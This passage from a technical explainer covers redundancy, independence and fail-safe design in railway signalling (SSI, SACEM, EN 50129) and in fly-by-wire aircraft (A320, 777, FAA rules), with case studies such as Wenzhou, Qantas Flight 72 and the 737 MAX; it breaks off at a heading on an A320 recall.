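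The formula covers only faults in design, so the random failures of B's hardware need a separate calculation. It also treats p and q as known numbers, when an assessor has only evidence about them. A textbook chapter, *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, distinguishes the real but unknown chance of failure from the probability the assessor can justify. It presents calculating the second as simple arithmetic, which is true only if the assessor's doubts about the two channels are unrelated. For example, if there is one chance in 1,000 that the specification for both channels omits a type of accident that accounts for 1 per cent of demands, this alone contributes a failure probability of one in 100,000, ten times the limit just calculated.

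The value of q is also hard to support with data. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that nobody was collecting figures on how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false. A 1 per cent chance of imperfection is therefore a judgement, though it is a more modest claim than a failure rate of one in a billion.

The limit applies only to failures to act, and a false alarm from B still stops the plant. In an aircraft, the second channel would have to take over and fly safely, so keeping that channel simple is much harder.

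## Computer-based railway signalling, 1985 to 2026

A signalling relay tends to fail into the safe state, but a damaged microprocessor may freeze, produce meaningless output or keep a signal at green. When railways began to replace relays with computers in the 1980s, they therefore had to design the rest of the system to bring about the safe state when a processor failed. British and French engineers did this in different ways, and the European standard now accepts both.

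### Three processors with one program

British Rail developed Solid State Interlocking (SSI) with the manufacturers GEC General Signal and Westinghouse. According to Rail Engineer's *Forty years of Solid State Interlocking* (2025), SSI first ran in 1984 at Dingwall in Scotland, on a line signalled by radio, and began controlling conventional signals at Leamington Spa on 8 September 1985.

Solid State Interlocking (SSI) does the same job as the notched blades of a Victorian lever frame. When a signaller requests a route, the computer looks up the rule for it. In an example from *Safety Assurance in Interlocking Design* (Morley, 1996), the rule checks that each set of points is either in the right position or free to move there, and that no conflicting route is locked. If every check succeeds, the computer locks the route and moves the points. Engineers write the rules for each station in a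 simple language, but the program that applies them is the same everywhere and takes up only about 20 kilobytes.

Three processors run identical copies of this program, and each compares the outputs of all three. If one disagrees with the other two, the system disconnects it, and the remaining two continue as long as they agree. Staff can then plug in a replacement, which the two working processors bring up to date before it joins them. Two processors that agree are enough for safety, so the third mainly keeps trains running when one fails.

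The central processors send commands to trackside modules that operate the points and signals. They contact the modules in turn, reaching each one every 0.6 to 1 second. If the messages stop, or if the duplicated circuits inside a module give different results, the module sets its equipment to the most restrictive state, such as a red signal. A computer failure therefore turns signals red, as a broken wire in a track circuit does.

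Since voting cannot catch a mistake in the shared program, British Rail kept the program small and checked it thoroughly. The programmers avoided interrupts, which let an outside event break into a program at any moment, so that analysts could follow the order in which it ran. The analysts compared each part with its requirements, confirmed that the program could reach every line, and calculated how long each step would take. The rules for individual stations were harder to check, since a large station has too many combinations of trains, points and signals to test.

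A large area needs several interlockings, which exchange messages when a route crosses the boundary between them. Morley modelled these messages mathematically and found design flaws that he called moderately serious. One danger he illustrates is a partly set route, which could derail a train. Because all three processors in an interlocking follow the same procedure for exchanging messages, their outputs would have matched despite the flaws. Morley also proved that a simple change would remove the flaws with almost no loss of speed.

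About 600 of these interlockings were still in service in 2025, with more than 50,000 trackside modules. Rail Engineer reports that the equipment averages ten years between failures, four times as long as its designers calculated. This figure shows the hardware is reliable, but it does not measure how many mistakes remain in the program or the station rules.

### One processor with coded arithmetic

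French engineers took the other approach for SACEM, which helps drive and control trains on line A of the RER, the Paris regional express network. They used a single processor and attached a check code to every important number so that a separate device could detect calculation errors.

The computer multiplies each number by a constant, say 97, adds a label specific to that variable, and stores the result. If x is 5 with the label 3, and y is 7 with the label 10, the computer stores x as 5 × 97 + 3 = 488 and y as 7 × 97 + 10 = 689. Adding them gives 1,177, which is 12 × 97 + 13. The answer is 12, and the remainder, 13, is the sum of the two labels.

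The remainder does not depend on the values of x and y, so engineers can work it out before the program runs. If a hardware fault changes one bit of the result, the remainder changes too. If the processor adds x to itself instead of to y, the remainder is 6. If errors are random, a wrong result has the right remainder about once in 97 times.

The real code keeps the ordinary value and the check part separate. Dolle (2007), an engineer at Siemens, gives the check part of a variable X as

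X_C = −(2^k × X_F mod A) + B_X + D

Here X_F is the ordinary value, A is the constant, 2^k is a scaling factor, and B_X is the label. D changes in every computing cycle, so the check also catches values left over from earlier cycles. The combined number 2^k × X_F + X_C leaves the remainder B_X + D when divided by A, as in the small example. In Siemens's systems A is around 10¹⁴, so the chance that a wrong value passes the check is around one in 10¹⁴.

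At the end of each cycle, a separate hardware device compares the remainders with the expected ones. If any differ, it sets all outputs to their restrictive state. The main processor can be an ordinary commercial one, because safety does not depend on its reliability.

Schiffel (2011) says in *Hardware Error Detection Using AN-Codes* that the checker, the decoder and the clock must work correctly, since an error in the checker could let a wrong output through and an error in the clock could hide a late output. She also notes that, under the published scheme, a processor could skip an entire program loop without being detected. The one-in-10¹⁴ figure is a calculation about random wrong values rather than a test result, because no published measurements showed what share of errors the code catches.

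The code can also expose errors made by the compiler, which translates the programmer's text into machine instructions. A second tool calculates the expected remainders directly from that text, so a compiler error produces a mismatch unless the second tool makes a matching error. Dolle argues that this is safe because different people developed the two tools. Knight and Leveson's experiment is a reason for caution about that argument, although the tools do different jobs and so have less opportunity to make the same mistake.

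The code cannot reveal a mistake in the program's design, because the processor is then correctly executing the wrong instructions. RATP, which runs the Paris metro and part of the RER, therefore had the SACEM software checked by mathematical proof. Analysts rewrote the specification in a formal language and worked out by hand whether the program matched it. They found about twenty design errors in software already developed by conventional methods, but the work was very expensive.

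For its next project, the driverless Météor line, RATP required formal methods from the start. Siemens used the B method, in which developers begin with a mathematical model of what the software must do and prove that each more detailed version preserves its properties. A later system for the Canarsie Line in New York needed more than 80,000 proofs, and a computer normally finds 80 to 90 per cent of such proofs without help. Dolle wrote that nobody had found an anomaly in software developed this way since Météor opened, but he worked for the supplier. Engineers still have to check by reading and testing that the model matches what the railway wants, and the proofs do not cover the data describing the track.

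### Three routes to fail-safety

EN 50129 allows both designs. At SIL 3 and SIL 4, a system must stay safe after any single random hardware fault that engineers recognise as possible. NEN's 2018 edition gives three ways to do this.

The first is composite fail-safety, which SSI uses. At least two independent items carry out the function, and a train may proceed only if enough of them agree. A single faulty item cannot cause danger, but the system must detect the fault before another item fails. Some faults stay hidden until a rare combination of inputs occurs, so the items also need regular automatic tests.

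In reactive fail-safety, which the coded processor uses, one item performs a function while an independent one checks for errors and forces a safe state if it finds one. A wrong output can therefore occur briefly, and the standard limits how long it can last. For example, if the computer controls a relay that takes more than 100 milliseconds to respond, stopping the wrong output within 100 milliseconds prevents the relay from moving. The system must also go to a safe state if it loses the checker.

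For inherent fail-safety, a single item such as the type N relay is enough, because none of its credible failures is dangerous. The standard lists the ways in which each kind of component can fail, and a supplier must justify ruling any of them out with theory, test results and experience. Designers often use inherently fail-safe parts inside the other two kinds of system, for instance to cut the power when a checker finds a fault. The checking device in the French system is one such part.

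A second channel is thus not always necessary, and having one is not always enough. The standard grades the possible architectures as follows.

| Architecture | SIL 1 and 2 | SIL 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| One channel with self-tests | Recommended | Not recommended |
| One channel, inherently fail-safe | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| One channel with an independent checker (reactive) | Recommended | Highly recommended |
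| Two channels, but independence or safe comparison not assured | Recommended | Not recommended |
| Two independent channels with fail-safe comparison (composite) | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Two diverse channels with fail-safe comparison | Recommended | Highly recommended |

Two computers rank below a single computer with a good independent checker if they share a weak point or if the comparison between them can fail dangerously. Diverse channels rank no higher than identical ones.

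Once a SIL 3 or SIL 4 system has detected a fault and entered its safe state, further faults must not release it from that state, and staff may cancel the restriction only as part of a controlled repair.

### What can link two items

The standard sorts the influences that could destroy the independence of two items into four types.

| | Physical | Functional |
|---|---|---|
| Between the items | Type A, such as a short circuit from one to the other | Type B, such as wrong data passing from one to the other |
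| From outside | Type C, such as heat, vibration or a bad supply voltage | Type D, such as wrong data arriving from another system |

How strictly designers must guard against type A depends on what the two items do. Primary independence applies between two main items whose joint failure would be dangerous, such as two computers that must agree before a signal clears. Secondary independence applies between a main item and an additional item that only checks it. Secondary independence can be less strict because the other main computer can still prevent an accident, provided that the system detects the first fault before that computer fails too.

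For primary independence, the standard recommends reinforced insulation, which gives the same protection as two separate layers. Designers need to consider the insulation between tracks on the same circuit board, layers within a board, wires in one cable and windings in one transformer. They should also limit the temperature inside transformers and optical couplers, because overheated insulation can turn to carbon, which conducts electricity. Any device protecting an intentional connection between the items should be inherently fail-safe. For secondary independence, basic insulation and ordinary protecting devices are enough.

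A changing current in one circuit can also induce a signal in a neighbouring circuit, even if the two don't touch. If independent items share a circuit board, each should have its own power network, or the common ground connection must be good enough to prevent this crosstalk even after a fault. Designers should show by calculation or measurement that the lines are far enough apart, and may have to double the distance or add shielding.

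A shared power supply can make several processors misbehave at once if its voltage is slightly outside the permitted range. The standard recommends a monitor that forces the system into a safe state before the wrong voltage can do harm. If a fault in the monitor would go unnoticed, there should be a second one. Where each computer has its own supply, comparing the computers' results can reveal a bad voltage in one of them.

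At SIL 1 and SIL 2, basic insulation is enough and designers may leave out the voltage monitor, as long as the resulting failures stay within the permitted rate.

### When two functions may share the burden

The standard assigns a SIL according to how often a function may fail dangerously.

| SIL | Tolerable dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
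| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

To achieve a safety integrity level (SIL), the supplier must satisfy the conditions for quality management, safety management and technical design as well as meet the numerical target. If a function needs a rate below 10⁻⁹, the supplier must either split it into independent functions or apply the SIL 4 methods and add other technical or operating measures.

Splitting a function can also let each part have a lower SIL than the whole, which makes development cheaper. To qualify, each part must be able to prevent the danger alone, use a different approach or technology, and not rely on the other's output. The supplier must analyse common-cause failures, and the teams developing the two parts must be sufficiently independent. Work done before the split and after the parts are combined must still meet the original, higher SIL, because a mistake there could affect both parts.

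The lights and barriers at a level crossing can count as independent, since each discourages people from crossing even if the other fails. A control function and its protection function do not, because the standard treats them as cooperating parts. Nuclear regulators centre their rules on separating control from protection, but in European signalling that separation does not entitle a supplier to a lower SIL.

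Two identical computers do not qualify either, since both run the same software. The standard still allows them, and does not require them to be independent of each other's systematic faults, provided the shared software meets the full SIL of the function. A designer may count the second computer when calculating the rate of random hardware failures, but may not use it to justify developing the software less carefully.

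Analysts treat information passed along a chain of systems in a similar way. If an interlocking gives a train control system wrong information about which tracks are occupied, the train control system can send a train into danger. The analyst must therefore add the two systems' failure rates instead of multiplying them.

### When the information is wrong

Comparing one processor with another does not help if the information was already wrong or missing when it reached them. Three failures between 2009 and 2017 began this way.

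On 22 June 2009, a Washington Metro train under automatic control ran into a stationary train near Fort Totten station, killing nine people. The track circuit there sent an audio-frequency signal through the rails from an electronic transmitter to an electronic receiver. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the transmitter had produced a stray oscillation that reached the receiver without going through the rails. The receiver responded as it would to the normal signal and indicated that the section was empty, although a train was standing in it. The control system therefore kept sending the following train commands to proceed.

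In the European classification this is a type A influence, a physical path between two items that should have had only the rails in common. The principle of the 1872 track circuit, that a train removes the signal, was still sound, but the newer electronics could supply a false signal in its place. The Board also criticised the Metro's management for failing to use, across the system, a better test for such faults that its engineers had developed after near-collisions at Rosslyn in 2005.

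On 23 July 2011, lightning at Wenzhou in eastern China blew a fuse in equipment that collected track circuit readings for the station's control computer. The computer kept using the last readings from before the fault, which showed an empty section. Lightning had also disturbed a track circuit, which stopped a high-speed train in that section. The signals behind it stayed green, and a second train ran into it, killing forty people.

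The State Council's investigation found serious design defects in the control equipment. It also blamed the Ministry of Railways for putting the equipment into service without adequate review, and the local railway for handling the emergency badly. Any number of processors would have shown the line as clear if they had all received the same old readings. SACEM's changing number D deals with leftover values inside the computer. Input equipment needs an equivalent that makes a reading expire unless it is renewed.

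The third failure, on the Cambrian Coast line in Wales, hurt nobody. The line has no conventional lineside signals, and a central computer sends speed limits to a display in the driver's cab. On the evening of 19 October 2017 that computer restarted automatically and did not reload the temporary speed restrictions. Four trains ran without them the next day. One approached a level crossing at 50 mph where the limit was 19 mph to give people using the crossing enough warning.

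Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch found that the system needed an independent check of the reloading to reach the required level of safety. The designer had intended signallers to provide this check by looking at a screen, but the screen showed the restrictions as loaded when they were not. A signaller who did everything correctly would therefore have confirmed the error. The signaller's only evidence came from the computer system, so the check was not independent, even though a person and a computer seem very diverse.

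### Positive Train Control becomes law

The most influential rail accident in the United States during this period occurred even though the signals were working. On 12 September 2008, a commuter train passed a red signal at Chatsworth in Los Angeles and hit a freight train head-on, killing 25 people. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that text messages had distracted the driver, and that the lack of equipment to stop the train automatically had contributed.

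Congress responded within five weeks with the Rail Safety Improvement Act of 2008. It required Positive Train Control on main lines with regular intercity or commuter passenger trains, and on the busier main lines of the largest freight railroads where trains carry chemicals that are poisonous to inhale. The system must prevent four things:

- collisions between trains
- derailments caused by excessive speed
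- trains entering a work zone without permission
- trains passing through points left in the wrong position

In a typical installation, a computer on the locomotive holds data on the train's position, the track ahead and the limits on the train's movement. It receives the state of signals and points by radio and calculates where braking must begin. If the driver does not slow down in time, the computer applies the brakes. The 1922 order for automatic train stop was based on similar reasoning but covered only selected railroads and divisions.

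The first deadline was the end of 2015. Congress later moved it to 2018, with extensions to the end of 2020 for railroads that met certain conditions. By then the system was working on all of the roughly 57,500 route miles that required it.

The law requires results rather than a particular architecture. Many railroads chose an overlay, which keeps the existing signalling and intervenes only when a driver exceeds the limits it sets. If the designers of an overlay did not follow the federal safety principles for such equipment, the railroad must show that the overlay reduces the risk of the accidents it is meant to prevent by at least 80 per cent. An overlay is a strong defence against a mistake like the one at Chatsworth because it does not depend on the driver's attention. However, it relies on the existing signalling, so it would not stop a driver who proceeded because the signalling falsely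 reported an empty track.

### The edition of 2026

CENELEC approved a new edition of EN 50129 in April 2026 and published it in May. According to BSI's *BS EN 50129* (2026), countries must adopt it as a national standard by 31 May 2027 and withdraw conflicting standards by 31 May 2029. Until then, the 2018 edition and the new one coexist.

The foreword lists changes to qualification tests, software tools for safety work, cybersecurity and the presentation of the insulation rules. The tables of recommended techniques also gain a column for Basic Integrity, the grade below SIL 1. None of the listed changes concerns the rules on independence. The draft of November 2024, reproduced in CENELEC's *EN 50129* (2026), renames the clause "Influences between items" to "Independence of items", which describes its purpose better.

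Cybersecurity matters to independence because an attacker can deliberately alter two channels, however far apart they are. The new edition states that an attack can affect safety but leaves the detailed requirements to other standards.

Equipment that railways have already accepted remains exempt. BSI notes that once a railway modifies part of such a system, the whole may no longer comply with any single edition, because the modified part follows the new edition and the rest follows the old one. Hundreds of 1980s interlockings are still in use, so systems that mix editions will probably be common.

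A companion standard, EN 50716, covers software and replaced EN 50128 in 2023. The older standard mentioned artificial intelligence only as a way of correcting faults, and advised against using it for this at any level from SIL 1 to SIL 4. EN 50716 still relies on a documented development process to show that software is safe. Engineers must trace each requirement through the design and code to a test, which is difficult for a model trained on examples because nobody writes down the rules it uses to reach a decision.

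## Fly-by-wire aircraft and shared computers, 1988 to 2026

On older airliners, rods and cables carried the pilot's movements to the hydraulic actuators that move the control surfaces. On fly-by-wire aircraft, computers read the pilot's controls, calculate how far each surface should move and send electrical signals to the actuators.

If a flight computer stops, another can take over, but a wrong command can drive a control surface to its limit and put the aircraft into a dive. A faulty railway computer can stop sending commands, but when a flight computer does so, another must continue to control the aircraft correctly.

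### The A320: two kinds of computer

The Airbus A320 entered service in 1988. *Electrical Flight Controls, From Airbus A320/330/340 to Future Military Transport Aircraft* (Briere, Favre and Traverse, 2001) describes its five main flight computers: two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs) and three spoiler and elevator computers (SECs). Elevators on the tail pitch the nose up or down, ailerons on the wings roll the aircraft, and spoilers are panels on top of the wings. All five computers work at the same time on different surfaces, and any one of them can keep the aircraft flying safely.

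Each computer has a command side and a monitor side, with separate processors, memories, power supplies and programs. The command side calculates an order and sends it to the actuator. The monitor side makes its own calculation and compares it with the order and with the position of the control surface. If the difference exceeds a set amount for more than a set time, relays disconnect the computer from the actuators and the next computer takes over.

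Setting these limits involves the same compromise that caused problems with the VC10's autopilots. Tight limits disconnect healthy computers, but loosening them lets some errors through, so engineers also have to check that the aircraft can withstand any error too small or brief to detect. A monitor can itself fail undetected, so the computers test themselves whenever the aircraft powers up, which is at least once a day.

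To guard against a shared design fault, Thomson-CSF built the ELACs around the 68010 microprocessor, and SFENA and Aerospatiale built the SECs around the 80186. The aircraft carries four different flight control programs. The computers sit in three places, and their cables take different routes under the floor, overhead and through the cargo compartment. If every computer fails, the pilots can still control the aircraft mechanically with the rudder and tailplane.

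Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, in *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, report two flights on which having two kinds of computer helped. On an A320, the air conditioning failed and both ELACs shut down in the heat, because one batch contained a component that did not meet its specified temperature range. On an A340, an unusual hardware failure temporarily disabled all three primary computers. In both cases, the other type of computer kept working, whereas extra computers of the same type might also have failed. The three engineers worked for Airbus, but the incidents are good evidence that the second type was worth having.

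They also warn that this diversity is becoming harder to maintain. With fewer component makers, two teams choosing parts separately are likely to pick some of the same ones, so Airbus now has them agree on different parts. The suppliers have merged too. Thales' *Flight Control Systems and Computers* lists both the ELAC and the SEC among the company's products, and Thales' *A320neo flight control computers certified* (2015) reports that the company developed both with Airbus for the newer A320neo. One company can still run two separate teams, but their independence now depends on how it manages them.

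### The 777: three channels with three lanes

Boeing's first fly-by-wire airliner, the 777, entered service in 1995 with a different design. *Boeing B-777* (Bartley, 2001) describes three digital flight computers, called channels, and four mostly analogue units that control the actuators. These four units read the pilot's controls and send the readings to the channels over three data buses. Each channel calculates commands in three parallel lanes, and two lanes can shut down a third whose output differs from theirs.

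The channels then compare orders, and each sends out the middle of the three values. If the orders are for 4, 4.1 and 15 degrees of movement, all three channels send 4.1. The computers treat sensors in the same way, using the middle of three radio altimeter readings. If one altimeter has already failed and the other two disagree, the computers reject both.

Bartley, a Boeing engineer, calls the nine lanes identical, but Flight International reports that the three lanes in each channel have different microprocessors and separate power supplies. Both can be right if Bartley meant that the lanes do identical calculations. Stuart Palin wrote in an online discussion that three different compilers translate the same Ada program for the three processors. His post is weak evidence by itself, but it fits the other accounts. This arrangement guards against a flaw in one processor or compiler, but any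 mistake in the program would be in all nine lanes.

To guard against such a mistake, the aircraft has a direct mode in which the analogue units ignore the channels and move the surfaces according to the pilot's controls. Cables also run to two spoiler panels and to a back-up control for the tailplane.

| Fault | A320 | 777 |
|---|---|---|
| One processor gives wrong orders | The two sides disagree and the computer disconnects | The other two lanes shut it down |
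| One type of processor has a design flaw | The other type of computer takes over | Each channel loses one lane and continues on two |
| A program contains a mistake | A different program can reveal it or take over, unless it has the same mistake | Voting cannot reveal it, but the pilots have direct mode |
| All digital flight computers stop | Mechanical rudder and tailplane | Direct mode and the remaining cables |

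The Seattle Times' *Computer With Wings* (1995) reports that Boeing received the final version of the main flight control software 11 months late and gave up a conservative development strategy as it hurried to meet its delivery date.

Some of the redundancy in these aircraft is there to keep them in service. The 777 may fly for up to ten days with two of its nine lanes out of action, provided they are in different channels, and for one day with a whole channel out. According to Traverse and colleagues, three computers would meet the safety target on the A340-600, and Airbus fitted a fourth so that the aircraft could take off with one already failed.

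Both manufacturers also put protective functions in the flight computers. An Airbus normally prevents the pilot from stalling the aircraft or banking too steeply. A 777 makes the controls heavier near the limit, but the pilot can override this by pushing harder. Nuclear regulators would want such functions in a separate protection system. Separation would help less on an aircraft, because a protective function that acts at the wrong moment can be as dangerous as one that fails to act.

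### The American rule since 2024

The main American rule on airliner systems is section 25.1309 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, whose safety criteria dated from 1970. A new version, published in the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), took effect on 26 September 2024. Each catastrophic failure condition must be extremely improbable, meaning about once in a billion flight hours, and must not result from a single failure. Hazardous conditions may occur about once in 10 million flight hours, and major ones about once in 100,000.

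The regulation does not define a single failure, but the FAA's accompanying guidance, Advisory Circular 25.1309-1B, includes any set of failures that "cannot be shown to be independent from each ...". If one broken fan makes two computers overheat, that counts as a single failure. The manufacturer has to show that failures are independent, and cannot assume it just because the equipment is in separate boxes.

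The guidance also tells manufacturers to look for events that could disable both a system and its safeguard, and lists sensors that supply several systems as a possible common cause. This is the nearest American aviation comes to the nuclear rule on separating protection from control, but it is more lenient in some cases. For example, a cargo fire protection system may have no back-up if a failure that disables it meets the criteria for a major condition, because the failure would be dangerous only if a fire also broke out.

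The new rule's biggest change concerns hidden failures. FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2022), which proposed the rule, gives the example of a Lauda Air Boeing 767 that took off in 1991 with undetected contamination in a valve controlling reverse thrust. A short circuit then deployed the thrust reverser in flight, and the aircraft crashed, killing 223 people.

The old rule limited the average risk across a fleet, but an aircraft that already has the hidden failure is one failure away from catastrophe. Where two failures can cause a catastrophe and one could stay hidden for more than one flight, the manufacturer must now show that more fault tolerance is impractical. It must also keep the probability that the hidden failure is present at or below 1 in 1,000, and the rate of the remaining failure at or below about 10⁻⁵ per hour. Every combination in the table gives an average risk of 10⁻⁹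 per hour. The last two are the FAA's examples.

| Chance that the hidden failure is present | Rate of the other failure, per hour | Result under the new limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁸ | Fails, because too many aircraft depend on one part |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁴ | Fails, because an affected aircraft is in too much danger |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | Passes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁵ | Passes |

For example, if a valve develops a hidden fault once in a million hours, staff must check it at least every 1,000 hours to stay within the limit of 1 in 1,000.

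The FAA had proposed applying that limit to all hidden failures that could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic condition. Garmin, which makes avionics, objected that the limit would apply even if three or four other failures also had to occur to cause the condition. The final rule instead requires manufacturers to eliminate such failures where practical and otherwise minimise how long they last. Unlike the European rule, it exempts systems that still meet the main targets once the hidden failure has happened.

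In fly-by-wire aircraft, pilots cannot feel through the controls what the surfaces are doing. The amendments therefore also require the aircraft to warn them when a control is near its limit, or when the system enters a mode that significantly changes how the aircraft handles.

### How independence lowers the required level

Failure rates do not cover mistakes in the requirements or software of complex systems. For these, the FAA accepts development assurance, which is planned work to find and correct such mistakes. The usual guides are ARP4754B, on developing aircraft and systems, and ARP4761A, on assessing their safety. SAE International, an engineering standards body, published both in December 2023. They are voluntary, but the FAA recognises the ARP4754 series as the industry standard for complex systems.

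Manufacturers assign each function a level from A, the strictest, to E, according to the harm an error could do. This level governs work on the function's requirements, and each item of hardware or software that carries out the function has its own level. A function whose failure could be catastrophic normally needs level A.

Two kinds of independence can make shared mistakes less likely. Functional independence means that two functions have different requirements, so one mistaken requirement is unlikely to affect both. Wheel brakes and reverse thrust, for example, both slow an aircraft on the runway but work differently. Item development independence means that items are developed separately, perhaps with different processors, programming languages and teams, so they are unlikely to share a design or coding mistake.

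Suppose a catastrophe can happen only if errors affect two parts of a design. The levels then depend on what the parts have in common:

| What is independent | Level for requirements | Level for hardware and software |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A | A |
| Items only | A | A and C, or B and B |
| Functions only | A and C, or B and B | A for the shared item |
| Functions and items | A and C, or B and B | The same as the function each item serves |

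Each part must also meet the level set for the worst harm it could cause alone. If two teams write different programs from one specification, the programs may qualify for level B, but the specification stays at level A because both programs would reproduce any mistake in it.

The saving from using a lower software level is smaller than it may appear. DO-178C, the aviation software standard, sets 71 objectives at level A, 69 at B and 62 at C. The number that someone other than the developer must check falls more, from 30 at level A to 18 at B and 5 at C. No experiment has shown that two programs at level B are as safe as one at level A. Knight and Leveson's results suggest that whether they are would depend heavily on which two programs were used.

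Aviation treats hardware and software differently. A single hardware failure must not be catastrophic, but regulators may accept a single program on which the whole aircraft depends if its developers followed the strict process required for level A. Traverse and colleagues point out that nothing clearly requires a system to tolerate errors in its own design unless the manufacturer wants a lower level. Airbus develops its flight controls to level A and also uses different programs rather than relying on one.

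Claims of independence need evidence from common-cause analysis, which includes common mode analysis as well as the zonal and particular risk analyses. Common mode analysis checks the assumptions in the failure calculations. Wherever a calculation multiplies two probabilities, engineers look for anything that could cause both failures, such as a shared specification, batch of components or maintenance procedure. This analysis might have found the component that disabled both ELACs, but only if someone had compared its actual temperature range with the documented one.

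### Many functions on one computer

Older aircraft had a separate computer for almost every function. In integrated modular avionics, of which the Boeing 777 was an early example, many programs share a few powerful computers. Aviation Today's *Boeing integrated avionics takes another step forward* (2003) describes a Honeywell system that handles flight management, navigation and other functions together. Boeing kept the flight control computers outside this system, and their data passes through a gateway that keeps the flight control buses separate from the rest.

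Sharing a computer depends on partitioning, which keeps programs from affecting each other's memory, timing or outputs. ARINC 653, an operating system standard, gives each program its own area of memory and a fixed slot in a repeating schedule. For example, the brake program might get 20 of every 100 milliseconds, the displays 30 and the fuel program 10. If the fuel program gets stuck in a loop, the operating system stops it after its 10 milliseconds, and the brake program still runs in its own slot. Programs exchange data only through channels that engineers set up in advance.

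DO-297, the companion guidance published in 2005, divides approval into stages. A manufacturer can gain acceptance for the computer, then for each program, then for the complete system, and finally for its installation in the aircraft. Changing one program does not necessarily require repeating all the work on the others.

The main attraction of shared computers is lower weight, with fewer boxes, cables and spare parts. Boeing estimated that the shared system on the 787 saved about 2,000 pounds. Cheaper processors weaken the case for sharing, but separate computers still need wiring and interfaces to exchange data, and these can fail too. Partitioning a shared computer also lets designers state exactly what each program may use, which is better than informally assuming that two boxes do not affect each other.

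A fault in a shared computer, its power supply or its operating system can affect every program at once. Losing the fuel display alone may be minor and losing the brake display alone may be major, but losing both along with several other functions may be much worse. The FAA therefore tells manufacturers to start from the effects on the whole aircraft when they assess integrated systems. Partitioning also does not protect against wrong data sent through a permitted channel. On processors with several cores, programs running at the same time compete for memory and can slow each other down.

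In 2020 the FAA found such a shared weakness on the 787. If the aircraft stayed powered for 51 days, the shared system could lose its check for out-of-date messages without warning. If a network switch then failed, the pilots could see misleading speed, altitude and engine readings. The FAA ordered airlines to switch the power off and on at regular intervals. Old readings had also looked like new ones before the Wenzhou train collision.

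Separate computers can have the same kind of problem. In 2015 Boeing found in laboratory tests that a software counter in the 787's generator control units would overflow after 248 days of continuous power. Each generator had its own unit, but all the units ran the same program. If all four main units had started at the same time, they would shut down together and cut off the main electrical supply. Sharing a computer increases the number of functions that one fault can disable, but giving each function its own computer removes shared software faults only if the software differs.

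### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth suddenly pitched down twice while cruising at 37,000 feet. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 people seriously.

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau traced the dives to one of the three units that supply air and motion data. The unit had begun sending occasional false values, including an angle of attack of about 50 degrees. The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. It is normally only a few degrees in cruise, and the wing stalls if it gets too high.

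The flight computers compared three angle of attack values but normally used the average of two. If one of them jumped, the computers kept using the previous good value for 1.2 seconds and then accepted new data. This worked for a single false value. But if another appeared just as the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers accepted it, falsely detected an approaching stall and pushed the nose down.

Three sensors, several computers and separate command and monitor sides did not prevent the dives, because the flaw was in the specified method. Huebener, Luckner and Weber (2024) note that designers of typical fly-by-wire systems still develop control laws from one common set of requirements before implementing them in different lanes. Comparing the lanes can reveal a mistake in implementing those requirements, but it can miss a mistake in the requirements themselves, because both lanes may implement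 them correctly.

The Bureau knew of one such event in 28 million hours of flying on the A330 and the similar A340. If the dives count as a hazardous condition, as the injuries suggest, that rate is within the permitted one in 10 million hours, though a single event is weak evidence of the true rate. The Bureau did not find that Airbus had ignored the rule. The safety assessment missed a particular timing of false data, and so did development assurance, the rule's main defence against such mistakes. This is a limit of the rule itself, since no practical process can guarantee finding every dangerous combination of inputs. Airbus redesigned the method.

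### The 737 MAX

Boeing added a function called MCAS to the 737 MAX, an aircraft without full fly-by-wire. MCAS tilted the tailplane to push the nose down when the angle of attack was high. An early version also required a second measurement, the load on the aircraft in a tight manoeuvre, to be high, and moved the tailplane by at most 0.6 degrees. Boeing later extended MCAS to lower speeds, removed the load condition and allowed 2.5 degrees per activation. A single false angle of attack reading could then trigger MCAS, and it could act again after the pilot had corrected it.

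The aircraft had two angle of attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. False readings triggered it repeatedly on Lion Air Flight 610 on 29 October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 on 10 March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

Boeing had classed unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as major, which allowed MCAS to depend on one sensor. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within a few seconds. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested this in a simulator by moving the tailplane, but without the other warnings that a failed sensor would set off. The crews lost control on both accident flights, where they had to deal with a stall warning and conflicting instrument readings while MCAS kept pushing the nose down. The assumption had some basis, because another Lion Air crew had switched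 off the tailplane motor and controlled the same fault on the same aircraft the day before it crashed.

The main problem was how Boeing applied the rule, which already prohibited a single failure from causing a catastrophe. If Boeing had classed the failure correctly, it could not have relied on one sensor, however rarely that sensor failed. An international review also found that Boeing had not kept the FAA fully informed as MCAS changed. But the guidance contributed too, because it let a manufacturer assume, without a realistic test, that pilots would respond correctly.

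The FAA's 2024 guidance is more demanding. Manufacturers should verify that the warnings appear, and that pilots will recognise them and can reasonably be expected to respond in time. Complex cases may need simulator or flight tests. If pilots might not respond as expected, manufacturers should consider the consequences and whether to change the design. But once the warnings seem recognisable and the workload reasonable, the analysis can still treat the pilots' response as certain, because the FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew errors.

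Boeing's revised MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and switches off for the rest of the flight if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and pilots can always overcome it with the control column. Switching off is acceptable because the aircraft can fly safely without MCAS.

### The A320 recall of November 2025

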